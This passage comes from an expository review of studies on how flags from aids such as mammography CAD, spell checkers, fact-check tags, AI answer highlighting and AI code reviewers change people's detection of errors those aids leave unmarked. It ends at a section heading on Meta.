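Povyakalo and colleagues scored each reader's ability as the share of women with cancer they recalled minus the share of healthy women they recalled, both without the aid. They measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it unaided. With the aid, the 44 less able readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. Unaided, the six most able readers found 40% of the 15 difficult cancers and the others found 29%. With the aid, the six found about 26%, a drop of 14.5 points (95% confidence interval, 3 to 26), and their advantage disappeared.

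The researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, and the estimate for the able readers rests on only about 90 decisions. People who do unusually well in one session also tend to do worse in the next, even if nothing has changed. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the drop, because readers' ability scores were not significantly related to how many cancers they found. But with only 50 readers, the study could have missed a real relationship. The drop may be partly real and partly due to chance in which readers did best the first time.

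It is also unclear how much of the loss came from unflagged cancers. The aid missed most of the difficult cancers, but the effect on able readers was not statistically significant when the researchers analyzed flagged and missed cancers separately. The later database scored ability from both sessions together, which avoided selecting readers on the basis of one good session. In that database, the best 10 to 20% of readers more often dismissed moderately difficult cancers that the aid had correctly flagged. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that flags may distract these readers, or that the many false flags may make them less suspicious of a doubtful spot when it is flagged.

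Even an able, diligent reader may notice a doubtful patch and then dismiss it because it has no flag. Alberdi and colleagues cite Hartswood and colleagues, who observed readers doing this. One reader described the reverse, saying of a doubtful case that "seeing the prompt I'll probably recall". The manufacturer's instructions warn users not to drop a finding because the device failed to mark it, but the warning helps only readers who realize they are doing so.

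The aid can also mislead a reader who follows the instructions perfectly. A reader who knows that the aid's output will appear in a minute may leave a doubtful patch alone on the first reading, expecting a flag if it matters. If no flag appears, the reader has no prompt to look at the patch again. This reader would have recalled the woman if there had been no aid, even though they never changed a decision because of a missing flag.

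Readers can reasonably treat a missing flag as evidence against cancer, but the strength of that evidence depends on the kind of cancer. In the British trial, the aid flagged 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. If the aid seldom flags harmless patches, a missing flag should cut the odds that a patch is an easy cancer to about a fifth of what they were, and the odds that it is a difficult cancer to about three-quarters. The patches that make an able reader hesitate are mostly of the difficult kind, so a missing flag is weaker evidence on the patches where these readers are most tempted to rely on it.

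### Where readers look

Detection scores don't show whether a reader who missed a cancer never looked at it or looked and dismissed it, but eye tracking sometimes does. In *The effect of computer-aided detection markers on visual search and reader performance*, Helbren, Fanshawe and colleagues showed 42 readers, 17 of them experienced, videos of CT colonography, a scan that lets the viewer move through an image of the inside of the bowel. Each of the 15 scans contained one polyp, a growth that can become cancerous, and the researchers made one version of each video with a flag and one without.

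According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), the flags drew readers' eyes to polyps sooner, but readers spent more time interpreting the scans. A flag can therefore help readers find one target faster without shortening the whole search. Each scan had only one polyp, so the videos can't show whether a flag in one place would have kept readers from looking at a polyp in another.

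Mammograms offer a better test, because the whole breast is in view and readers choose where to look. Gommers and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms with and without support from a modern AI system. With the AI, the radiologists were more accurate overall, looked longer at the places that contained lesions, and looked at less of the rest of the breast. Their reading time hardly changed. Drew and colleagues had found the same narrowing of attention in people searching for letters. Looking at less of the image is a risk only if the AI misses something in the part left out, which will be rare with an accurate AI.

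### What clinic records can show

Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reports on the first large American comparison, which covered more than 222,000 women and 429,000 mammograms. Women who went to clinics with an aid were more likely to get a false alarm, and the aid didn't clearly improve cancer detection. Alberdi and colleagues, who attribute the study to Fenton and colleagues (2007), add that biopsies increased. These results fit the British trial's finding that false flags swayed readers more than correct ones did. In 2011, Fenton and colleagues extended the comparison to 1.6 million mammograms from 684,956 women and again found little benefit.

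Results from other clinic studies differ. Alberdi and colleagues list three in which radiologists detected significantly more cancers with an aid, and others in which it made almost no difference. Clinics that buy an aid may differ from those that don't in their radiologists, patients or equipment, and researchers can't fully correct for this using the records.

A real loss can also go unnoticed in records, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening, 860 of them have cancer (the UK rate), and the aid flags three-quarters of the cancers. If radiologists detect flagged and unflagged cancers at the rates given in Patient Care, they will find about 614 cancers without the aid and 601 with it. Totals of that size often vary by about 25 by chance, so the records would suggest that the aid made no difference. Yet with the aid, the radiologists would have missed 16 of the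 80 unflagged cancers they would have found without it, or one in five.

To see that loss, a researcher needs to know where the cancer was, which places the aid flagged, and which places the reader considered suspicious. Clinics seldom keep all three together. The cancers nobody found matter most, but they enter the records only if the woman later becomes ill or a later screening reveals them.

In a randomized trial, women are assigned at random to have their mammograms examined by the aid, so differences between clinics can't bias the result. The trial still measures only the net effect of everything that changed. Kunar and colleagues describe a British trial by Gilbert and colleagues (2008) in which one reader with an aid detected about as many cancers as two readers without one. Removing the second reader and adding the aid each affected the number of missed cancers, and the total can't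 be used to separate the two effects.

The same difficulty applies to the newest trials of AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. Radiologists usually read the low-risk ones once and the highest-risk ones twice, with the AI's marks on suspicious places. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers among about 53,000 women, versus 262 in the comparison group, and did 44% less reading. False alarms were only slightly more common with AI.

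Follow-up results in 2026 included cancers that women discovered between screenings, the closest thing in clinic records to a count of misses. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. If radiologists had begun to overlook large numbers of cancers that the AI left unmarked, the rate should have been higher with AI. But they could still have missed slightly more unmarked cancers while catching many more marked ones. The change from two readers to one may also have affected the results, and the trial wasn't designed to separate that effect. The results are good evidence that women were better off with AI in this program, but they don't show much about how carefully radiologists searched the areas it left unmarked.

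One way to measure how flags affect the cancers readers miss would be to plant known cancers in ordinary clinical work. Kunar and colleagues describe a study by Evans and colleagues (2013) that inserted 50 mammograms with cancers into a screening service's normal workload. Readers missed a larger share of them than when cancers were common. Inserting the 50 took six months, because adding them faster would have disrupted the service. Dividing them between flagged, wrongly flagged and unflagged cases would leave fewer than 20 of each, too few to detect a difference of four or seven points.

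### Baggage screening

This kind of test is much easier to run in airport security. Scanners can now draw a frame around a suspected explosive, and many airports use software that occasionally inserts a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. An airport could randomly frame some of these fictional threats and not others, then compare the results with those of screeners who work without frames. Within months it would have far more test cases than a clinic could collect in years.

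The result would not transfer directly to radiology. A screener who is unsure about a bag can have it opened in a few minutes, while a radiologist who is unsure about a patch has to recall a worried woman for more tests, so the two have different reasons for clearing a doubtful case. Screeners also learn at once when they miss a fictional threat that had no frame around it, so they can discover that an unmarked bag isn't necessarily safe, whereas radiologists seldom get such feedback.

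## Written text: proofreaders, headlines and AI answers

A writer gets even less feedback than a radiologist about the errors an aid misses. If both the spell checker and the writer miss a wrong word, the letter goes out with the mistake, and the recipient may not mention it or even notice. But people usually read text from beginning to end, so a writer who rereads the whole letter will at least look at every error. Researchers who study text have also asked people directly what they think a missing flag means.

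### Editing with the checker on or off

Gadala and colleagues' experiment could not measure whether a spell checker makes people miss more of the errors it doesn't flag, because every participant had one. An earlier study by Galletta and colleagues (2005) included people without one. Sixty-five students at an American university edited a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out") and five correct passages that it flagged by mistake. The researchers split the students into a stronger and a weaker half by their verbal scores on standardized admission tests.

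The checker helped students fix the errors it flagged, especially the weaker students, who caught up with the stronger ones. The stronger students did best on the errors it missed when the checker was off. With it on, they left about twice as many of these errors in the letter and did no better than the weaker students. Both groups also introduced errors by following the checker's false flags.

Galletta and colleagues had expected the weaker students to lose the most, because they thought these students would trust unmarked text more. As in the British mammogram trial, the more able people had more to lose, since the weaker students missed more of these errors even without the checker.

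Galletta and colleagues conclude that able writers rely on the checker too much and stop looking for the errors it misses. They suggest that people like to avoid effort, and so readily believe a document is clean when the software marks nothing. The scores fit this explanation, but they also fit others. The researchers counted the errors left in the letter but did not report how long students searched or what they thought about the unmarked text. Students who had just judged ten flags, half of them false, may have had less patience for the rest of the letter.

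The size of the effect is also uncertain. Each combination of checker and ability had only about 16 students, who each edited one letter with five unflagged errors. If the stronger students left twice as many of those errors with the checker on, they left at most 2.5 on average without it, so the increase was at most 2.5 errors per person.

The researchers chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged errors, so their letter can't show whether the checker helped people in ordinary writing. They cite a test in which Word's grammar checker caught only six of the 20 most common grammar errors. That 30% hit rate is well below the 45% and 61% at which the flags in the letter-search experiments would have neither helped nor hurt. Checkers have improved a great deal since then, so a modern one may well do better.

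### Headlines without a warning

News headlines make it easier to study what people believe about unmarked material, because readers don't have to search for anything. After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began attaching the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to some false stories. Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what people post, so they may have checked an untagged headline and found it true, or never looked at it. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) predicted in *The Implied Truth Effect* that some readers would assume that fact-checkers had found untagged headlines true. Warnings on some false headlines would then make the others more believable.

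Their argument is Bayesian and doesn't require readers to be careless. In their model, a reader starts with a belief about how likely a headline is to be true. The reader also has a view of how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it, and how often they get it wrong. The residual error formula from the code example gives a version of the same calculation. Write p for the probability that a headline is false, c for the share of headlines the reader thinks fact-checkers examined (their coverage), and e for the share of those they misjudge. The fact-checkers' hit rate is then c(1 − e), and their false-alarm rate is ce:

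chance that an untagged headline is false = p(1 − c(1 − e)) / [p(1 − c(1 − e)) + (1 − p)(1 − ce)]

An untagged headline is less likely to be false than the average headline, as long as the reader thinks that fact-checkers examine some headlines and are right more often than wrong. Suppose a reader thinks that half of all headlines are false and that fact-checkers make no mistakes. If fact-checkers examine 75% of headlines, the chance that an untagged one is false falls from 50% to 20%. If they examine only 10%, it falls to 47%. If they also put a "true" tag on every headline they verify, an untagged headline must be one they didn't examine, so the chance goes back to 50%.

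Pennycook and colleagues tested the first prediction on 5,271 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines. Half of the participants saw a "disputed" tag on six of the false headlines. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 in the group that saw no tags. In the group that saw tags, the tagged false headlines averaged 0.187 and the untagged false headlines averaged 0.229. Untagged true headlines were also rated higher in that group, by a similar amount (0.542, compared with 0.530 in the group that saw no tags).

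These effects are small. A missing tag raised the rating by an estimated 0.011 (95% confidence interval, 0.005 to 0.018), about a third as much as a tag lowered it. The researchers suggest that many participants may not have noticed or understood the tags.

In their second experiment, the researchers asked 1,568 people, all willing to share political content on social media, whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them true. One group saw the headlines unmarked. The second saw "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and the third also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true ones. The researchers explained the stamps beforehand and told participants that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines.

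| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16% | 14% |
| False, not stamped | 30% | 36% | 27% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46% |
| True, not stamped | 41% | 45% | 35% |

With "FALSE" stamps only, people became more willing to share the false headlines that had escaped a stamp. When the experimenters added "TRUE" stamps, this effect disappeared, as the model predicts. It even reversed slightly, which the model does not predict, so that people were less willing to share an unstamped headline than if there had been no stamps at all. The researchers think this suggests that people consider more than accuracy when they share. For example, an unstamped headline may look like a poor choice next to one with a "TRUE" stamp. A drawback of the "TRUE" stamps was that people also became less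 willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked.

### What people thought a missing tag meant

People in the second group were right, on average, to trust unstamped headlines more, because only four of those 20 were false, compared with half of all 32 headlines. But this trust also made them more likely to share each of the four false ones.

Some people even believed that fact-checkers had verified the untagged headlines. In the first experiment, the researchers asked some participants who had seen tags what a missing tag meant, and 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline. In the second, 38.3% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps gave this answer, and another 6.3% wrote that an unstamped headline could be either verified or unchecked. In the group that also saw "TRUE" stamps, 16.0% said that unstamped headlines had been verified.

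These figures are probably the best direct evidence that many readers mistake missing flags for approval, but the answer options may have inflated them. Under the rules the experimenters had explained, fact-checkers had verified 12 of the 20 unstamped headlines and had not examined the other eight. The correct answer was therefore "either", but participants had to write that in. Some of the 38.3% may have chosen "verified" because it was the likelier of the two answers offered.

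The warnings could do more harm than good if fact-checkers tag too few false headlines. The break-even formula applies here if willingness to share replaces detection. With the second experiment's figures, warnings reduce the sharing of false headlines only if they cover more than about 32% of them. For the accuracy ratings in the first experiment, the threshold is about 21%. Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold at one-third. They add that a missing tag may have less effect if people believe that most headlines go unchecked. The threshold would then be lower, because readers who expect few tags learn little from a missing one.

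They also describe two practical problems that a high hit rate would not solve. According to a leaked email, Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it, and the story circulated untagged in the meantime. Fact-checkers also tend to tag only blatant fabrications, so a slanted account of a real event would get no tag and might seem more credible because the fabrications around it were tagged.

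The evidence since then is mixed. The second experiment repeated the finding with a different tag and a different question, but the same researchers ran it. At about the same time, a Dartmouth College team tested the "disputed" tag and a stronger "rated false" tag in a smaller experiment, and neither changed how accurate people thought the untagged headlines were. The two results may not conflict, because if the true effect is the 0.011 from the first experiment, a study with a fifth as many participants would detect it only about a third of the time. The larger effect of the red stamps comes from a single experiment, in which the experimenters had just told people that fact-checkers had examined most of the headlines.

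### Highlights in AI answers

AI assistants often write long answers that mix true and false statements, and the false ones usually read as smoothly as the true ones. Researchers have built tools that score how likely each phrase is to be right. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to show these scores in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. One design colored every phrase on a scale from red (probably false) to green (probably true). Another colored only the phrases that scored below a threshold, as an ordinary attention-directing aid does. A third showed the scores as numbers.

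In the first experiment, participants saw an answer to a question about Beyoncé's films next to a source text they were to treat as correct. About half of the information in the answer was wrong. The second experiment used a medical question and a question about human resources. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the AI and how easy it was to check the answer.

| | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, first experiment | Ease of checking, second experiment |
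|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Every phrase colored | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Only doubtful phrases colored | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

People liked the fully colored version best and trusted it more than the plain text. They also found it easier to check in the first experiment, but the difference in the second was too small to be reliable. The two highlighted versions got similar ratings for trust. Everybody saw the plain version first, which may have affected all of these comparisons.

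Coloring every phrase, like adding "TRUE" stamps to headlines, leaves no unmarked text for readers to misinterpret. But the study's participants only gave ratings and rankings, and didn't have to find any errors. In the first experiment, the researchers also set the scores by hand, so the highlights were accurate. The study therefore can't show what readers do when a false phrase is green, or when it has no color in the version that marks only doubtful phrases. A false phrase might mislead readers more if it is green than if it is unmarked, because green explicitly reassures them.

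Higher trust isn't obviously good when an answer is half wrong, but Do and colleagues argue that the highlights helped people calibrate their trust. Participants who had thought the plain answer was inaccurate trusted the AI more after seeing it mark the errors, and those who had thought the answer was accurate trusted the AI less. This is weak evidence, because only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had thought the plain answer was accurate, and extreme first ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate again.

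Designers expect marks on high-confidence text to raise trust and marks on low-confidence text to lower it, according to *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), which tests such designs in a large randomized experiment. But marking only the doubtful phrases also raised the IBM participants' trust, perhaps because they gave the AI credit for admitting its mistakes.

A designer can also remove the doubtful text. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI answers that highlighted the doubtful parts, highlighted the reliable parts, left out the doubtful parts or made them vague. People trusted the AI more when it left doubtful parts out or made them vague, and they thought these answers were just as good. Like the earlier experiments, this one recorded opinions, not how many errors people found. Removing doubtful text is useful if the detector catches every error, but any errors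 it misses stay in the answer, and the reader has no sign that the AI's original answer had doubtful parts.

### Highlights that mark support

Highlights can also show where an AI's answer comes from. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) instructed AI models to repeat the user's question with the key facts marked, then to mark where their step-by-step working used those facts. Each fact has the same color in both places. In a word problem about 12 apples, for example, the "12" would be highlighted in the question and again in the calculation. Unlike an ordinary flag, which marks a possible error, these highlights suggest that a statement has support.

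To test whether the highlights help people check answers, the researchers collected 120 answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made a copy of each with the highlights removed. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had at most two minutes per answer.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
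| Correct answers that students accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 55% | 72% |

Students with highlights were about 25% faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. Results varied widely between students. If the two groups were about the same size, the 17-point drop in accuracy on wrong answers is probably real, though it could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The 6-point gain on correct answers could easily be due to chance.

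The highlights seem to have made students more willing to say "correct" without improving their judgment. Their d-prime, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.1 with highlights and 1.4 without, calculated from the group averages. One reason may be that a highlight can show that the AI copied a number correctly from the question, but errors of arithmetic and logic often occur in the steps between the highlighted facts. The study didn't record where the errors were or where students looked, so it can't confirm this.

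Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI models are right more often than not, and estimate that highlights would improve people's judgments over a realistic mixture of answers. The figures support this if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time and both kinds of mistake matter equally, but often they don't. If an AI is right 90% of the time, then for every 100 answers, highlights would save readers from rejecting about five correct ones and lead them to accept about two more wrong ones. The highlights would then do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. For a medical question, it could be far more than three times as bad.

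### Errors that a model repeats

Many tools choose which phrases to highlight by looking for signs of uncertainty in the AI's output. One method is to ask the AI the same question many times and see whether its answers agree. If one answer dates Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize to 1901 and another to 1903, the date is doubtful. The method fails when the AI gives the same wrong date every time.

In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They split answers from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open AI model, into separate claims. For each claim, they generated 20 more answers to the same question, took those that mentioned the matter, and calculated the share that contradicted the claim. Five people who didn't know these scores then judged 2,000 of the claims and had to cite an outside source for every verdict. The last column is calculated from the other two.

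| Share of answers that contradicted the claim | Claims | Share of claims that were wrong | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1,562 | 5.8% | 91 |
| 20% to 40% | 122 | 36.1% | 44 |
| 40% to 60% | 66 | 47.0% | 31 |
| 60% to 80% | 81 | 72.8% | 59 |
| 80% or more | 169 | 87.6% | 148 |

Disagreement between answers is a good sign of error, since the share of wrong claims rises steadily down the table. But about a quarter of the wrong claims (91 of 373) are in the top row, where the AI rarely or never contradicted itself.

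A tool that flagged every claim below the top row would have a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, almost the same as the AI reviewer in the search calculations. Its unflagged material would be much riskier, however, because about 19% of these claims were wrong, compared with 2.5% of the lines of code. As a result, 5.8% of unflagged claims would be wrong, compared with 0.7% of unflagged lines. An answer with 15 claims would contain 0.7 unflagged errors on average. A leading AI model would make fewer errors than this one, and these rates would change.

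Generating more answers doesn't solve the problem. If an AI makes the same false claim 95% of the time, about 5% of its answers will contradict the claim whether the tool compares 20 of them or 2,000. Comparing more answers only gives a more precise estimate of that 5%.

Zhang and colleagues' own tool reads the AI model's internal activity as the model writes and estimates how much repeated answers would have disagreed, without generating those answers. They suggest that this activity may reveal uncertainty that never appears in the text, which would help catch errors the AI repeats from one answer to the next. But the tool learned from the disagreement scores and shares much of their weakness. Of the 40% of claims it rated safest, 6.3% were wrong.

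Errors like these may also be the hardest for readers to catch. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of AI marked doubtful passages in AI answers and explained their suspicions. They were suspicious of very exact details, vague wording, internal contradictions, and claims that conflicted with what they already knew. A false claim that an AI repeats every time may show none of these signs. It could be a popular misconception that is common in the AI's training text, and the reader may well believe it too. The aid and the reader would then miss the same errors, which is the worst case in the calculations by Strigini and colleagues. Readers who ask the same AI to confirm the claim are also likely to get the same wrong answer.

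A tool that compares an AI's claims with outside sources can catch errors the AI repeats, but it cannot check claims for which it finds no source.

### Whether readers treat unmarked AI text as checked

Zhang and colleagues warn that when a tool like theirs highlights parts of an answer, a user "may reasonably infer that the unhighlighted remainder has been checked". They point out that the danger is greatest with errors the AI repeats confidently, because these get the lowest uncertainty scores.

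The word "checked" is ambiguous here, though it wasn't for lines of code. Zhang and colleagues' tool scores the claims it finds throughout the answer, so its coverage is high. But it looks for signs of uncertainty and doesn't compare the claims with the facts. A reader who knows that the tool examined the whole answer could still wrongly assume that it had fact-checked the claims.

They didn't test the warning on readers. The headline experiments support part of it, since many participants believed that fact-checkers had verified the untagged headlines. But those participants had just read about fact-checkers, or had seen their tags on other headlines. People who see a few shaded phrases in an AI's answer may not think that anyone has verified the rest.

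The closest evidence from AI answers is Mei and colleagues' main experiment. It tested a tool that marks doubtful phrases and sentences, ranks them in a side panel and explains what might be wrong with each. Eighteen people each checked two long AI answers as if about to pass them on to a teammate. They used the tool for one answer, and for the other saw only a label on each sentence rating its support as low, medium or high. They could make only five checks per answer, such as looking up a claim on Wikipedia.

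With the tool, people finished in 22 minutes on average instead of 29, and almost all of their checks were on claims that contained an error. With the labels, about a third of their checks were on correct claims. Their verdicts were right 73% of the time with the tool and 63% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Thirteen of the 18 said the tool pointed out details they would normally have assumed were right.

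In interviews, some of the same people described neglecting the rest of the text. Six worried that the marks broke up their reading or distracted them from the answer as a whole. One admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully, and another said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence the tool had not marked. A third, however, said that when not in a hurry they spent extra effort looking for problems outside the marked parts, in case the tool had missed something.

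These remarks are about behavior rather than belief. People had only five checks, so it was also sensible to use them on the marked claims. Mei and colleagues don't report how many errors people missed in unmarked text, and they had no group without marks, so the marks' effect on those misses is unknown.

The warning is therefore mostly untested for AI answers. None of these studies surveyed readers' views on the unmarked parts of an AI's answer, or compared how many unmarked errors readers found with and without highlights.

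## Code review: experiments and a deployed system

Researchers can plant faults in a program and count how many of them people find with and without an AI reviewer, a comparison that the studies of AI answers lack. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues did this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) with 29 developers who had programmed for 11 years on average. The developers completed 72 reviews of six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game. Each program had a Java and a Python version of 75 to 528 lines.

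The researchers planted 48 faults across the 12 versions. They mostly chose faults that made the code harder to maintain without breaking it, such as duplicated code or a comment that contradicted the code, because about three-quarters of the problems reviewers find in practice are of this kind. The rest were functional errors, such as a function that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

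Most developers reviewed three programs, each under a different condition. In one condition they had no aid. In another they started from a GPT-4 review with comments attached to the code, and could keep, edit, delete or add to those comments. In the third they started from a review that listed every planted fault and nothing else. To see how people would use a perfect aid, the researchers wrote this review, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers that an AI had generated it.

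| | No aid | GPT-4 review | Review listing every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they started from | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues they kept from it | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in their final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues they added themselves | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted faults in a typical final review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Distinct lines with a comment, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
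| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Average confidence in their review, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers reported about four more issues with the GPT-4 review than without an aid, but they were no more likely to report a planted fault. The extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of all the issues from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, and the other issues GPT-4 had raised averaged 1.6.

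The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average. Since total detection didn't change, 42% is roughly the break-even hit rate for these developers, close to the 45% calculated for the reliable flags in Moher and colleagues' letter experiment. In the researchers' model, the GPT-4 review had almost no effect on the odds of reporting a planted fault, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from half the odds to double. For a fault that half of unaided reviewers find, that means a detection rate between 33% and 66% with the aid. The researchers say their sample may have been too small.

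The developers showed no sign of quitting early. They took longer on average with either kind of review than without one, although the differences were not statistically reliable.

### Fewer distinct lines

Together, the developers who started from the GPT-4 review commented on 371 distinct lines, 23% fewer than the 484 of the unaided developers. Tufano and colleagues take this as evidence that an AI review concentrates people's attention on the places it mentions. However, the number of lines each developer commented on did not differ reliably between conditions.

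Reviewers who start from the same list make the same comments, so together they can cover fewer lines even if each comments on as many as before. Suppose two unaided reviewers each comment on 20 lines and four of those lines are the same, which makes 36 distinct lines. If both instead keep an AI's comments on the same ten lines and each adds ten lines of their own, they cover at most 30. In the Java version of a program that converts numbers, three unaided developers raised eight issues in places where only one of them had commented, compared with three such issues among three developers who started from the GPT-4 review.

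This matters to a team that assigns two people to each change, hoping they will notice different things. It is weaker evidence that each person searched less. If developers had searched the rest of the code as carefully as usual and added their findings to GPT-4's, each would probably have commented on more lines than an unaided developer. They commented on an estimated five more lines, with a margin of error from 18 fewer to 28 more, so the experiment can't show whether they searched less. Developers may also read a line carefully and find nothing to say about it, so comments are an incomplete record of attention.

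Two of the researchers later described the result more strongly in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026), which says that an AI review is a counterproductive starting point because reviewers overlook problems in other parts of the code. They may be right, but the line counts show only that the reviewers, taken together, commented on fewer different places.

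Developers who started from the list of planted faults had none left to find, and they added 5.6 other issues on average. Unaided developers reported 7.7 issues, of which about two were planted faults (half of an average of four), leaving about 5.7 others. A short and entirely correct list therefore doesn't seem to have reduced the number of other issues people noticed. The same comparison can't be made for the GPT-4 review, because the developers might have found many of its issues themselves.

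The confidence ratings give indirect evidence about whether people think an AI has checked the code it didn't comment on. Developers who believed this should have felt surer of their final reviews, but the developers' confidence hardly changed. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on how well a reviewer understands the program, which a list of issues does little to improve.

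### The faults GPT-4 missed

Tufano and colleagues don't compare how well developers with and without the GPT-4 review detected the planted faults it missed, so their results don't directly measure how much the review reduced detection of those faults. They conclude that developers with the review found barely any planted faults beyond those it listed, and their published averages allow a rough estimate of how many.

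GPT-4 listed 42% of the planted faults, and the final reviews contained 50%. If developers kept every planted fault that GPT-4 listed, they found about 14% of the faults it missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). If they discarded about one in five, as they did with GPT-4's issues in general, they found about 28% of the faults it missed.

How large a loss this is depends on how hard the missed faults were. If GPT-4's misses were no harder than the other faults, unaided developers found half of them, and the unflagged cost was between 22 and 36 points. GPT-4 may well have missed the harder ones, though. If unaided developers found 70% of the faults that GPT-4 listed, they found only about 36% of the ones it missed, and the cost falls to between 8 and 22 points. At the extreme, if unaided developers found everything GPT-4 listed, there may have been no cost at all. (These figures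 treat medians and averages as interchangeable, so they are approximate.)

The researchers have published their data and the GPT-4 reviews, so someone could replace these guesses with a count. Developers had about 96 chances to report a planted fault in each condition, and about 56 of those would involve faults that GPT-4 missed. With so few, a reanalysis could easily fail to detect a drop of less than about 25 percentage points in how often developers reported the missed faults.

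GPT-4 raised no issues in the Python stopwatch, which contained four planted faults, so developers who reviewed it with the aid saw no flags. The letter experiments didn't test this situation properly. But only about two developers per condition reviewed each program, too few to show how a review with no flags affects people.

### A colleague's comment

Reviewers often see colleagues' earlier comments on the same change. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether such a comment makes later reviewers miss other bugs. Each of 85 developers reviewed one of two Java changes online. Each change contained two bugs of one type and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs.

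In the first change, the comment was about a method that would crash if passed an empty value. Reviewers seldom check for this because they expect the calling code to prevent it. In the second, the comment was about an unusual input that produced a wrong answer, which reviewers normally look for.

| | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First change: other bug of the same type | 62% (13 of 21) | 12% (2 of 17) |
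| First change: bug of a different type | 67% (14 of 21) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| Second change: other bug of the same type | 45% (10 of 22) | 32% (8 of 25) |
| Second change: bug of a different type | 59% (13 of 22) | 64% (16 of 25) |

The comment about the seldom-checked bug made developers five times as likely to find another bug of that kind, even though nobody had flagged the second one. The comment about the familiar kind of bug made no reliable difference. A flag can help people find unflagged faults, rather than miss them, by reminding them of a kind they would not have thought to look for, so its effect on an unflagged fault may depend on how similar the two faults are.

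Bugs of the other type are the better test of whether the comment distracted people. Developers found fewer of them with the comment in both changes, but neither difference was statistically reliable. Across the two changes, the detection rate was 63% with a comment and 71% without, and the true difference could be anything from a loss of nearly 30 points to a gain of about 11. The experiment therefore can't rule out a loss as large as those in the letter experiments. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would probably have found only a trivial effect, but the 15-point drop in the first change is not trivial.

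The result also may not carry over to AI reviewers. Human reviewers are unlikely to take a colleague's single comment as a complete list of the problems in a change, but they might take a tool's comments that way because it has processed every line.

### Highlights and labels in code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers corrected short AI-written Python programs, sometimes with highlights on the pieces of code that earlier programmers had most often changed. They changed the unhighlighted code about as often with highlights as without. With highlights, they left 87.1% of the unhighlighted pieces as they were. With nothing highlighted, they left 79.3% of all pieces as they were, but about 87% once the faulty pieces that the highlights would have marked are excluded. In one of the three tasks, correcting the single highlighted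 piece was enough to pass all the tests but left the program wrong on a rare input. Three of the nine people with those highlights submitted that mistake, compared with two of the 11 without any, but these numbers are too small to show an effect.

Eye tracking records attention more directly than edits or comments do. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated for some participants and not for others. Participants looked at a passage longer when it was labeled, by up to 60% for the more complex code. The length of their eye jumps, which the researchers use as a sign of thoroughness, did not change. So a mark can hold people's gaze even when it doesn't indicate where the faults are. Reviewers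 had at most ten minutes per file, so they may have spent less time on the rest of the code, but the study compared only the labeled passages and can't show whether they did.

### Spotlight at Meta

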